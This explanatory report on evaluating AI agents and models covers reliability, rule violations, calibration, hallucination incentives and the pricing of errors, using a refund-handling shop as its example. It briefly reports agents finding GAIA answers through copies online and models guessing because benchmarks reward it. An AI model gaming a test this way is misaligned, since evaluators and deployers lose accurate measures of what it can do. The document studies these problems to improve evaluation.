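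Reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The table gives the range of scores across the 15 agents on the dashboard.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
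| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Most agents coped well with failing tools but were more sensitive to how a task was worded, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks allow only a few valid sequences of actions, so a misreading does less damage. On an open-ended task, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different web search. The shop should therefore test its assistant on real complaints in customers' own words.

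The overall score has grown slowly partly because robustness makes up a third of it and was already high for weak agents. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.92 on robustness, which left better models little room to improve. The lack of progress on outcome consistency is stronger evidence that reliability is improving slowly, because scores on that metric are still well below 1.

The consistency results also changed between versions of the study. The preprint's formula gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome. *New Paper*, a post about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, therefore reported outcome consistency of only 30% to 75%. The final version corrected the formula and blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including copies online, but the general conclusion did not change.

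Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. Their two benchmarks cover few of the jobs that agents do, and the choice of metrics and weights is subjective. GPT-4o may misjudge violations. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The last concern may be minor, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' scores varied between runs at least as much at zero as at higher temperatures. Some variation remains at zero partly because the load on the provider's servers changes. A temperature of zero is also a poor way to get consistency because it can reduce accuracy. In one harness, it cut DeepSWE-preview's accuracy from 31.4% to 20.4%.

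The study also tried only one harness per benchmark, and the choice of harness could matter a lot. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers from the papers' code. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 51.3% in another harness. A shop can't assume that a model will be as reliable in the shop's harness as it was in Princeton's.

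### Smaller models and consistency

Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally better on calibration, robustness and safety, but that smaller, cheaper ones were often at least as consistent. They attribute this to a larger model being able to solve a task in more ways, which makes its runs differ more. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) partly fits this finding. Of the models it compared, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini was the most consistent in the sequence of tools it called, while Llama 3.3 70B was significantly less consistent than all the closed models. But Llama comes from a different company, so size may not be the reason.

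Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) also found evidence against this in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, which asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), typically answered 50% to 80% of the questions consistently. Models with 50 to 80 billion parameters seemed much more consistent. Both results may be right, since multiple-choice questions don't allow the different solution paths that an agent can take.

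Part of the small models' advantage in the Princeton study may also come from tasks they always fail, which count as consistent. A buyer who wants to save money with a small model should check its pass^k on the actual work, because repeated failure does not raise pass^k.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The study's safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are:

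**safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)**

Severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore has a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were each 0.80, including safety in the average would raise its reliability from 0.80 to 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average for this reason and recommend treating it as a hard constraint, which an agent has to meet however well it does elsewhere.

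The safety score can hide serious problems because it is also an average. Low-severity violations in 4% of tasks give the same score, 0.99, as severe ones in 1%. One agent on the dashboard broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity slightly above medium, and still scored 0.97. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use the same product of frequency and severity but warn that the harm from agents is often heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A shop with 10,000 requests a month would do better to count severe violations directly, since a 1% rate means 100 of them a month.

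Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which is a concern for anyone automating refunds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) extends the idea of a constraint to the other metrics. It keeps the metrics separate and has the tester set a minimum for accepting each one before any runs, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

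### Whether better models make these measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept in *New Paper* that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. For autonomous, high-stakes work, they say reliability stops mattering only when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%.

The objection is partly right for outcome consistency. At a given average accuracy, consistency is lowest when every task has the same chance of success. An agent with 90% accuracy can therefore score anywhere from 0.64 to 1, but at 99% the lowest possible score is 0.96. The remaining difference can still matter when the same kind of request comes up often. An agent with a 1% chance of failing each time has a 37% chance of completing 100 such requests without a mistake.

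A more accurate agent isn't necessarily more reliable in every respect. Nadgir and colleagues ran five Codex agents repeatedly on tasks on which the best agents scored close to the maximum. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, although the sample was small. But the agents succeeded in 93% of runs while reporting an average confidence of only 32.1%, and their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. Accuracy on standard wording also doesn't show how an agent will handle a rephrased request, or whether its rare failures will misplace files or delete them. A high accuracy score may therefore justify fewer tests of consistency, but it doesn't justify skipping tests of calibration, rephrased requests or the severity of failures.

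### What repeated runs cost

Suppose the shop has 200 test requests and pays $0.30 per attempt. Testing each request once costs $60. The Princeton design needs at least 12 attempts per request: five identical ones, five with different wording, one with faults and one with changed formats. The resulting 2,400 attempts cost $720.

Having a person judge every result at $2 each would add $4,800. The shop can avoid most of this cost by having staff decide the right outcome of each request once, for about $412, and automatically checking the agent's decisions against those outcomes. τ-bench does something similar by checking whether the database ends up in the expected state.

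The shop has to repeat requests to find out which of the two agents it has, but repeats are not the best way to measure average accuracy. With 1,000 attempts, it would learn more about the steady agent's average by running 1,000 different requests than by running 200 requests five times each, because repeating a request adds no new information about that agent.

Repeated runs also show how much of a difference between models is luck. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's score on 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. If a cheaper model scores two points lower in a single run, that isn't enough to tell whether it is worse. Their experiment was expensive, using 25.58 billion tokens over 60,000 runs, or about 430,000 per run.

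*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests that a company can spend less by starting with two or three runs per request and adding more where the results differ or a mistake would have serious consequences. The company should also budget for later tests, since Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

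## Measuring whether a model knows when it is wrong

If the refund assistant were less confident about the decisions it gets wrong, staff could review only its low-confidence decisions. This requires both calibration and discrimination, which is the ability of confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the assistant states its confidence on 100 difficult requests, and staff then check every decision.

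| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, weighted by the number of decisions in each group, or bin:

**ECE = sum over bins of (share of decisions in the bin × gap)**

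For the assistant, this is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.15. A perfectly calibrated assistant would score 0. Most of the error comes from the 90% bin. A shop that left the 50 decisions in that bin unchecked would expect 5 mistakes but get 15.

**AUROC**, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 61 right and 39 wrong decisions form 2,379 pairs. The right decision has the higher confidence in 1,056 of them and ties in 837, so the AUROC is 0.62.

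The **Brier score** is sensitive to both properties:

**Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²**

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer has a squared difference of 0.81 and a right answer 0.01. The assistant's Brier score is 0.25, the same as it would get by stating 50% every time.

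These figures need a fair amount of data. With only 20 decisions in the lowest bin, a 10-point gap could easily be chance. The 20-point gap in the top bin is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. Small samples also push ECE up, because it counts chance gaps in either direction as error.

### Calibrated but useless

Suppose another assistant also gets 61 decisions right but states 61% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.24, both better than the first assistant's. But its AUROC is 0.5, so staff can't use its confidence to find the 39 mistakes.

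A model can also be poorly calibrated but still give its right decisions higher confidence than its wrong ones. An assistant that states 99% confidence in every right decision and 95% in every wrong one is badly overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.36 if the calculation uses ten equal bins. But its AUROC is 1, and staff could catch every mistake by reviewing the decisions with stated confidence below 97%.

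Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. The shop can use its records to read the first assistant's 90% as 70%, its 70% as 60% and its 50% as 40%. On those 100 decisions, the ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.225, though the correction will hold next month only if the requests are similar. The AUROC stays at 0.62 because relabelling doesn't change the order of the scores. A buyer comparing models should therefore give discrimination more weight when choosing which answers to review. Calibration matters for deciding whether a review is worth its price.

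A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't mean that a model makes few false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error.

### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so averaging the probabilities of the tokens in its answer gives a confidence figure without any extra generation. A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Or the developer can train a second model, or a much simpler probe that reads the first model's internal activations, to predict whether an answer is right.

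In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model they had trained to reason before answering. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

| Method | Extra work | AUROC | ECE |
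|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Token probabilities | None | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Probe | Almost none | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Separate classifier | A second large model | 0.66 | 0.07 |

Token probabilities best separated correct answers from wrong ones, but they were far too high. The model usually reaches an answer while reasoning, so by the time it writes the answer down, the words have probabilities near 1. Relabelling could correct these inflated values, but which method separates answers best depends on the task. On mathematics problems, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.52 and the classifier 0.78. The classifier's calibration worsened on unfamiliar material, where its ECE rose to 0.24. Customers of a closed model can use token probabilities only if the provider returns them.

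Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge tends to give incompatible answers, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and judged whether its answers were consistent. If they weren't, it gave no answer. The table shows the results, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

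| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed a third to two-thirds of the errors but required three calls to the model instead of one. The model can generate the two answers in parallel, so most of the added delay comes from comparing them. The check also discarded between 3 and 13 points' worth of correct answers.

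Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. The steady agent that always fails on foreign currency would agree with itself on all of those requests. Agreement is also harder to measure for agents, because the shop would have to repeat the decision without paying the refund twice.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this makes guessing the best strategy for a model in doubt. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance has none. If two models know the same things and only one guesses when unsure, the guesser will rank higher.

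"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so they may unintentionally select for guessing.

Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from questions a model declines to answer. In a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the rest. When both models were instructed to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

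Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs:

**penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)**

If a model has a probability p of being right and the confidence target is t, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) points. This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the best strategy is to answer only then, as instructed. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%. Human exams such as the older American SAT used similar penalties.

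Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same four models that did the consistency check. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. The consistency check improved every model's score under the stated penalties, although it had made every model look worse under ordinary accuracy grading.

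The proposal is limited because real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and because it applies the same penalty to every mistake, though some are much worse than others. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI when it came out, and the scoring favours OpenAI's newer small model over its older one, but anyone can check the arithmetic. It is less certain how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks, because neither paper compares versions of the same model trained under the two kinds of grading.

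### How training changes calibration

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, tends to produce good calibration, because the model does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A well-calibrated pretrained model still makes mistakes. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern that would let the model work them out.

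Later training can undo this calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but no longer did after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

The cause is similar to the problem with benchmarks. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, this training raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%. ECE on that dataset also fell, from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model was right more often. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model's Brier score on HotpotQA after training was 0.37, the same as its error rate. A model gets that result by stating 100% confidence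 every time, so the trained model's stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that its measure of overconfidence on AIME mathematics problems rose from 0.483 to 0.556 during training with the ordinary reward.

Among newer commercial models, the four tested on SimpleQA were strongly overconfident, but the Codex agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested were greatly underconfident. A business therefore has to measure a new model's confidence against its accuracy, rather than just subtract a few points from it.

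### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that confidence counted. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score from the usual point for a right answer:

**reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²**

A right answer at 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01. For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, p. That expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

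Some scoring rules fail here because the model could learn to give bad answers on purpose. With the logarithmic score, another common measure of confidence, a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.19, while an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, earns 0.

The table compares RLCR with ordinary training. An RLCR model normally writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence, and the last row shows the results without that analysis.

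| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA tokens | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 142 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 300 |
| RLCR, no analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 | 56.5% | 0.26 | 179 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lost about one point of accuracy, but it used 2.7 times as many tokens. Dropping the uncertainty analysis kept most of the improvement and used only 23% more tokens than the ordinarily trained model. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty raised its tokens to 224 and lowered its ECE only to 0.34. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward, which supports the view that models guess partly because training rewards it.

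At Claude Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million tokens, the additional 157 tokens would cost about a third of a cent, while a staff review costs the shop $2. Whether the extra tokens save any reviews depends on discrimination. RLCR's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, much better than the 0.50 of ordinary training but low enough that staff would still find many wrong answers among the confident ones. Calibrated confidence can also help combine repeated answers. Across seven datasets, a vote weighted by confidence was more accurate than a plain majority vote.

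These results come from one model with 7 billion parameters. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. RLCR can also reduce accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, it lowered ECE on LiveCodeBench programming problems from 0.393 to 0.231, but accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%.

The same paper's own method, DCPO, optimises correctness and confidence separately to avoid this loss. Compared with ordinary training, it cut average ECE across programming benchmarks from 0.287 to 0.175, while accuracy stayed practically the same (51.4% and 51.5%). *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward but also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. Only whoever trains the model can apply these methods, so the shop can benefit only by choosing a model whose developer has used one.

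### The Omniscience index

Artificial Analysis runs a public test that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions about business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its main result, the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. This corresponds to a confidence target of 50% in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. The test also reports a hallucination rate:

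**hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not get right**

The denominator includes partial answers and refusals, so the rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't give the right one.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, released in October 2026, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. In the table, Carbon's shares of right and wrong answers, and Fable's share of wrong answers and hallucination rate, are calculated from the other published figures.

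| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |

Fable has more knowledge than Carbon, but it usually answers even when it doesn't have the right answer. It gives about 9 points more right answers and about 17 points more wrong ones, so it would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one. If the penalty were three times the credit, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2, assuming neither model changed its answers. Fable might abstain more if the instructions mentioned the penalty. Carbon's introductory list price was also a fifth of Fable 5.1's.

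A low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself, because a model can achieve a rate of zero by refusing every question. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right. On the test's earlier question set, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

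Results have changed considerably since the test began. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that in November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above 0, and that Anthropic led because its models had low hallucination rates, while xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. Even then, general ability did not reliably predict Omniscience scores. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but hallucinated often, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did well on Omniscience.

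The index measures when a model chooses to answer and doesn't use confidence percentages. It tests knowledge the model remembers, whereas a refund assistant takes its facts mainly from the complaint and the order. A good net score therefore doesn't show that the assistant will notice a doubtful claim.

### Reasoning length and model size

Evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning makes a model better at spotting its own mistakes. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that Lacombe and colleagues found larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, with accuracy falling sharply while confidence stayed high.

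*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. If a model starts from a first guess and each later step builds on it, the reasoning will look more consistent and the model will become more confident, but the answer will be no more likely to be right than the first guess was. The argument assumes that the model never abandons this guess, which is often false. For example, Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counted them correctly by spelling out the word.

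*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite effect on tasks with several valid solutions. Models that reasoned at length became less confident as the tasks got harder, while those that reasoned briefly stayed confident even as they missed more solutions. The results probably conflict because longer reasoning helps when it turns up alternatives and hurts when it only elaborates on a mistake.

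The evidence on size is more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally better calibrated. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* cites work by Wen and colleagues in which small models were overconfident throughout, while larger ones were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. But size doesn't eliminate overconfidence. The same paper cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which every model was overconfident, by 20 to 60 percentage points.

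Switching to a smaller model or a different effort setting can change how often answers marked "90% confident" are correct, even if overall accuracy stays the same. After either change, the shop should rebuild its table of confidence bins before using it to decide which reviews staff can skip.

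## Putting a price on errors and delay, then choosing

A Pareto frontier gives a buyer a shortlist, but the buyer still has to choose from it. Suppose the refund shop has narrowed its choice to two models. The quick model costs $0.01 per request, takes 5 seconds and gets 10% of decisions wrong. The slow model costs $0.20, takes 60 seconds and gets 3% wrong. Both are on the frontier because the quick model is cheaper and faster and the slow model is more accurate.

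Cost-of-pass does rank them, at about $0.01 and $0.21 per success, but the ranking is the same whether a mistake costs the shop $0.50 or $50,000. The metric is calculated as if somebody notices each failure and tries again. When a wrong decision reaches the customer instead, the choice depends on what that mistake costs.

### Expected loss per query

In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) proposed converting every measure into dollars using three prices. The price of error is the most that the company deploying the model would pay to avoid one mistake. The price of latency is the most it would pay to avoid one second of waiting, and the price of abstention is the most it would pay to avoid one case in which the model gives no answer.

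**expected loss = cost + price of latency × seconds + price of error × chance of error + price of abstention × chance of abstention**

The best model for a job is the one with the lowest expected loss. If waiting costs nothing and both models always answer, the quick model's expected loss is $0.01 plus 10% of the cost of an error, and the slow model's is $0.20 plus 3% of that cost. The losses are equal when an error costs $0.19 ÷ 0.07, or about $2.71. Above that, the shop should use the slow model.

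If waiting costs one cent a second, or $36 an hour, the slow model's extra 55 seconds add $0.55 to its loss. The break-even price of error rises to $0.74 ÷ 0.07, or $10.57. The table gives the expected loss at three prices of error.

| Price of error | Quick, free waiting | Slow, free waiting | Quick, 1 cent per second | Slow, 1 cent per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.11 | $0.23 | $0.16 | $0.83 |
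| $5 | $0.51 | $0.35 | $0.56 | $0.95 |
| $20 | $2.01 | $0.80 | $2.06 | $1.40 |

The price of latency depends on who is waiting, and it is close to zero for work that runs overnight. Zellinger and Thomson contrast a hospital that uses a model for medical notes with a shop's search engine. At the hospital, an error probably costs over $100 and a minute's delay perhaps $1. In the shop's search engine, an error costs perhaps $1, but even a tenth of a second's delay drives customers away. The formula simplifies by putting the same price on every second of delay, when a customer may not mind the first ten seconds but leave after thirty.

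Putting a price on errors can also rule out models on the frontier. Say a third model costs $0.15 per request and gets 8% of decisions wrong. It is on the frontier because it is cheaper than the slow model and more accurate than the quick one. But if waiting costs nothing, it beats the quick model only when an error costs more than $7, and the slow model only when an error costs less than $1, so it is never the best choice. The shop could get the same 8% error rate for about $0.06 per request by sending two in seven requests, chosen at random, to the slow model and the rest to the quick one.

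### When the model should decline

The same prices determine when a model should hand over a case. Once the assistant has drafted a decision, the shop has already paid for the tokens, so only errors and abstentions matter. If the draft has a probability p of being right, using it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × the price of error, while declining costs the price of abstention. The assistant should therefore answer only if:

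**p > 1 − price of abstention ÷ price of error**

If a handover costs $2, the threshold is 80% when an error costs $10 and 98% when an error costs $100. If an error costs $2 or less, the assistant should always answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970.

The rule can lead to the wrong choice if the confidence figure is inaccurate. Suppose the assistant's stated confidence is 90% on a group of requests, but it gets only 70% of them right. Because 90% is above the 80% threshold, it answers them, at an expected loss of $3 per request. Handing them over would have cost $2 each, so overconfidence costs the shop $1 per request. An assistant with a stated confidence of 99% that is right 85% of the time is also overconfident, but this costs the shop nothing, because 85% accuracy is still enough to justify answering.

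Public tests and training rewards have prices like these built in. The Omniscience net score has a threshold of 50%, which suits a company whose errors cost twice as much as its handovers. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a common training reward (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining) sets the same threshold. At the shop's prices, a model that maximized this reward would still answer too often.

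Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer rarely makes it abstain when it should. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a wrong answer would lose between 0.1 and 100 times the points a right one gained. The models answered almost everything even at the highest penalties. The researchers then replaced the models' own decisions with a rule that accepted an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough to justify the risk. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano, for example, went from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale where never answering scores 0. But all ten still scored below 0 because their stated confidence was far too high for the rule to catch enough errors, so a deployer would have done better not to use them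 for these questions.

A model that declines often may be reacting to the prompt's wording rather than weighing the consequences of a wrong answer. This was true of the 12 versions of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, that Moon tested. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

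A deployer should therefore apply the threshold in the harness, using confidence scores calibrated against its own records. Calibration on other data may not carry over. When Moon calibrated scores on one set of trivia questions and applied that calibration to another, the external threshold did worse at 75% than offering the model the option to abstain.

Developers can also train a model for a particular price of error. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) varied the penalty for wrong answers during training and found that models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model meant to adapt to any penalty. A customer with a different price of error would then need a different model.

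### Estimating the price of error

The cost per successful task in OpenAI's scorecard leaves out the harm from a wrong result that nobody catches. To estimate that harm, a company has to work out what usually follows a mistake. Zellinger and Thomson do this for medical diagnosis, using the cost of malpractice lawsuits:

**price of error = average cost of a lawsuit × chance that an error leads to one**

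They calculate the second term with Bayes' theorem, multiplying the number of lawsuits per diagnosis by the share of lawsuits that involve a real error, then dividing by the number of errors per diagnosis. Their inputs are as follows.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a lawsuit | $500,000 | A study's average payout of $485,348 |
| Lawsuits that involve a real error | 2/3 | The same study |
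| Lawsuits per diagnosis | 1 in 100,000 | One claim per doctor every 13.5 years, three diagnoses an hour |
| Errors per diagnosis | 1 in 100 | Rough guess from a study in which 1 in 20 adults a year experienced an error |

The result is $500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100), or $333, but the paper's text gives the price as "about $1,000". *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (Zellinger, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, repeats both figures.

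The error rate is the weakest input. If 1 diagnosis in 20 were wrong, the price per error would fall to $67, and if 1 in 300 were wrong, it would rise to $1,000. A higher error rate makes each error appear cheaper because the same number of lawsuits is spread over more errors.

A rough estimate is often enough, because the company only needs to know whether its price for an error is above or below the break-even price. If a hospital had to choose between the quick model and the slow one, with waiting priced at a cent per second, even $67 would be well above the break-even price of $10.57. The gap between $333 and $1,000 matters only for closer decisions, such as the paper's comparison of a large model with a cascade, where the break-even price reaches $1,000 if waiting is very expensive.

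The shop can estimate the average cost of an error from a sample of past decisions that staff have checked. Suppose one error in five is a refund it should have refused, at a cost of $34. The rest are valid claims it rejected, which cost an average of $4 each in staff time and lost business, after subtracting the money it keeps when customers give up. The average cost of an error is then 0.2 × $34 + 0.8 × $4, or $10.

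### Whether the most capable model usually wins

Zellinger and Thomson used their formula to ask when reasoning models are worth the extra money. They tested three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B) and three non-reasoning models (GPT-4.1 and two Llama models), all from 2024 and 2025, on 500 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per problem and took up to ten times as long.

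When waiting was free, the reasoning models had the lower expected loss once an error cost more than $0.20. If a person needs five minutes to redo a problem, a mistake costs more than that at any wage above $2.40 an hour. When waiting cost up to $5 a minute, the reasoning models generally had the lower expected loss above $10 per error. At $10 a minute, the break-even cost of an error rose to $100. These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives $0.01 instead of $0.20, and its introduction gives $10 instead of $100.

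The $0.20 figure compares the average of the three reasoning models with the average of the other three, which isn't a choice any buyer faces. Qwen3 cost $0.88 per million output tokens, compared with $8 for o3 and R1, so a buyer who picked it would probably have broken even sooner. Zellinger and Thomson also used problems from MATH's public training set, which the models may have seen before.

One study concluded that companies automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available, because errors cost far more than tokens. Other studies support this for some kinds of work. Erol and colleagues found that reasoning models were the most cost-effective for complex quantitative problems, large models without reasoning for knowledge-intensive tasks, and small models for basic arithmetic and similar tasks.

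Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), who work for the hardware maker Lenovo, found a similar pattern in *The Reasoning Tax*, using 151 test runs on seven benchmarks. They divided the percentage points of accuracy gained from reasoning by the factor by which token use increased. By this measure, reasoning did best on mathematics and well on coding, where each step depends on the one before. It did poorly on tests of recalled knowledge, because thinking for longer can't supply a missing fact.

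Wani and colleagues set the break-even point of their score at 1, which implies a low price of error. Suppose reasoning multiplies the tokens by ten and raises accuracy by two points, which gives a score of 0.2. If an answer without reasoning costs $0.01, reasoning adds about $0.09. At a price of error of $10, lowering the error rate by two points saves $0.20 per answer, so the shop should pay for reasoning despite the low score. Wani and colleagues do say that users should adjust the break-even point to the value of accuracy in their own work.

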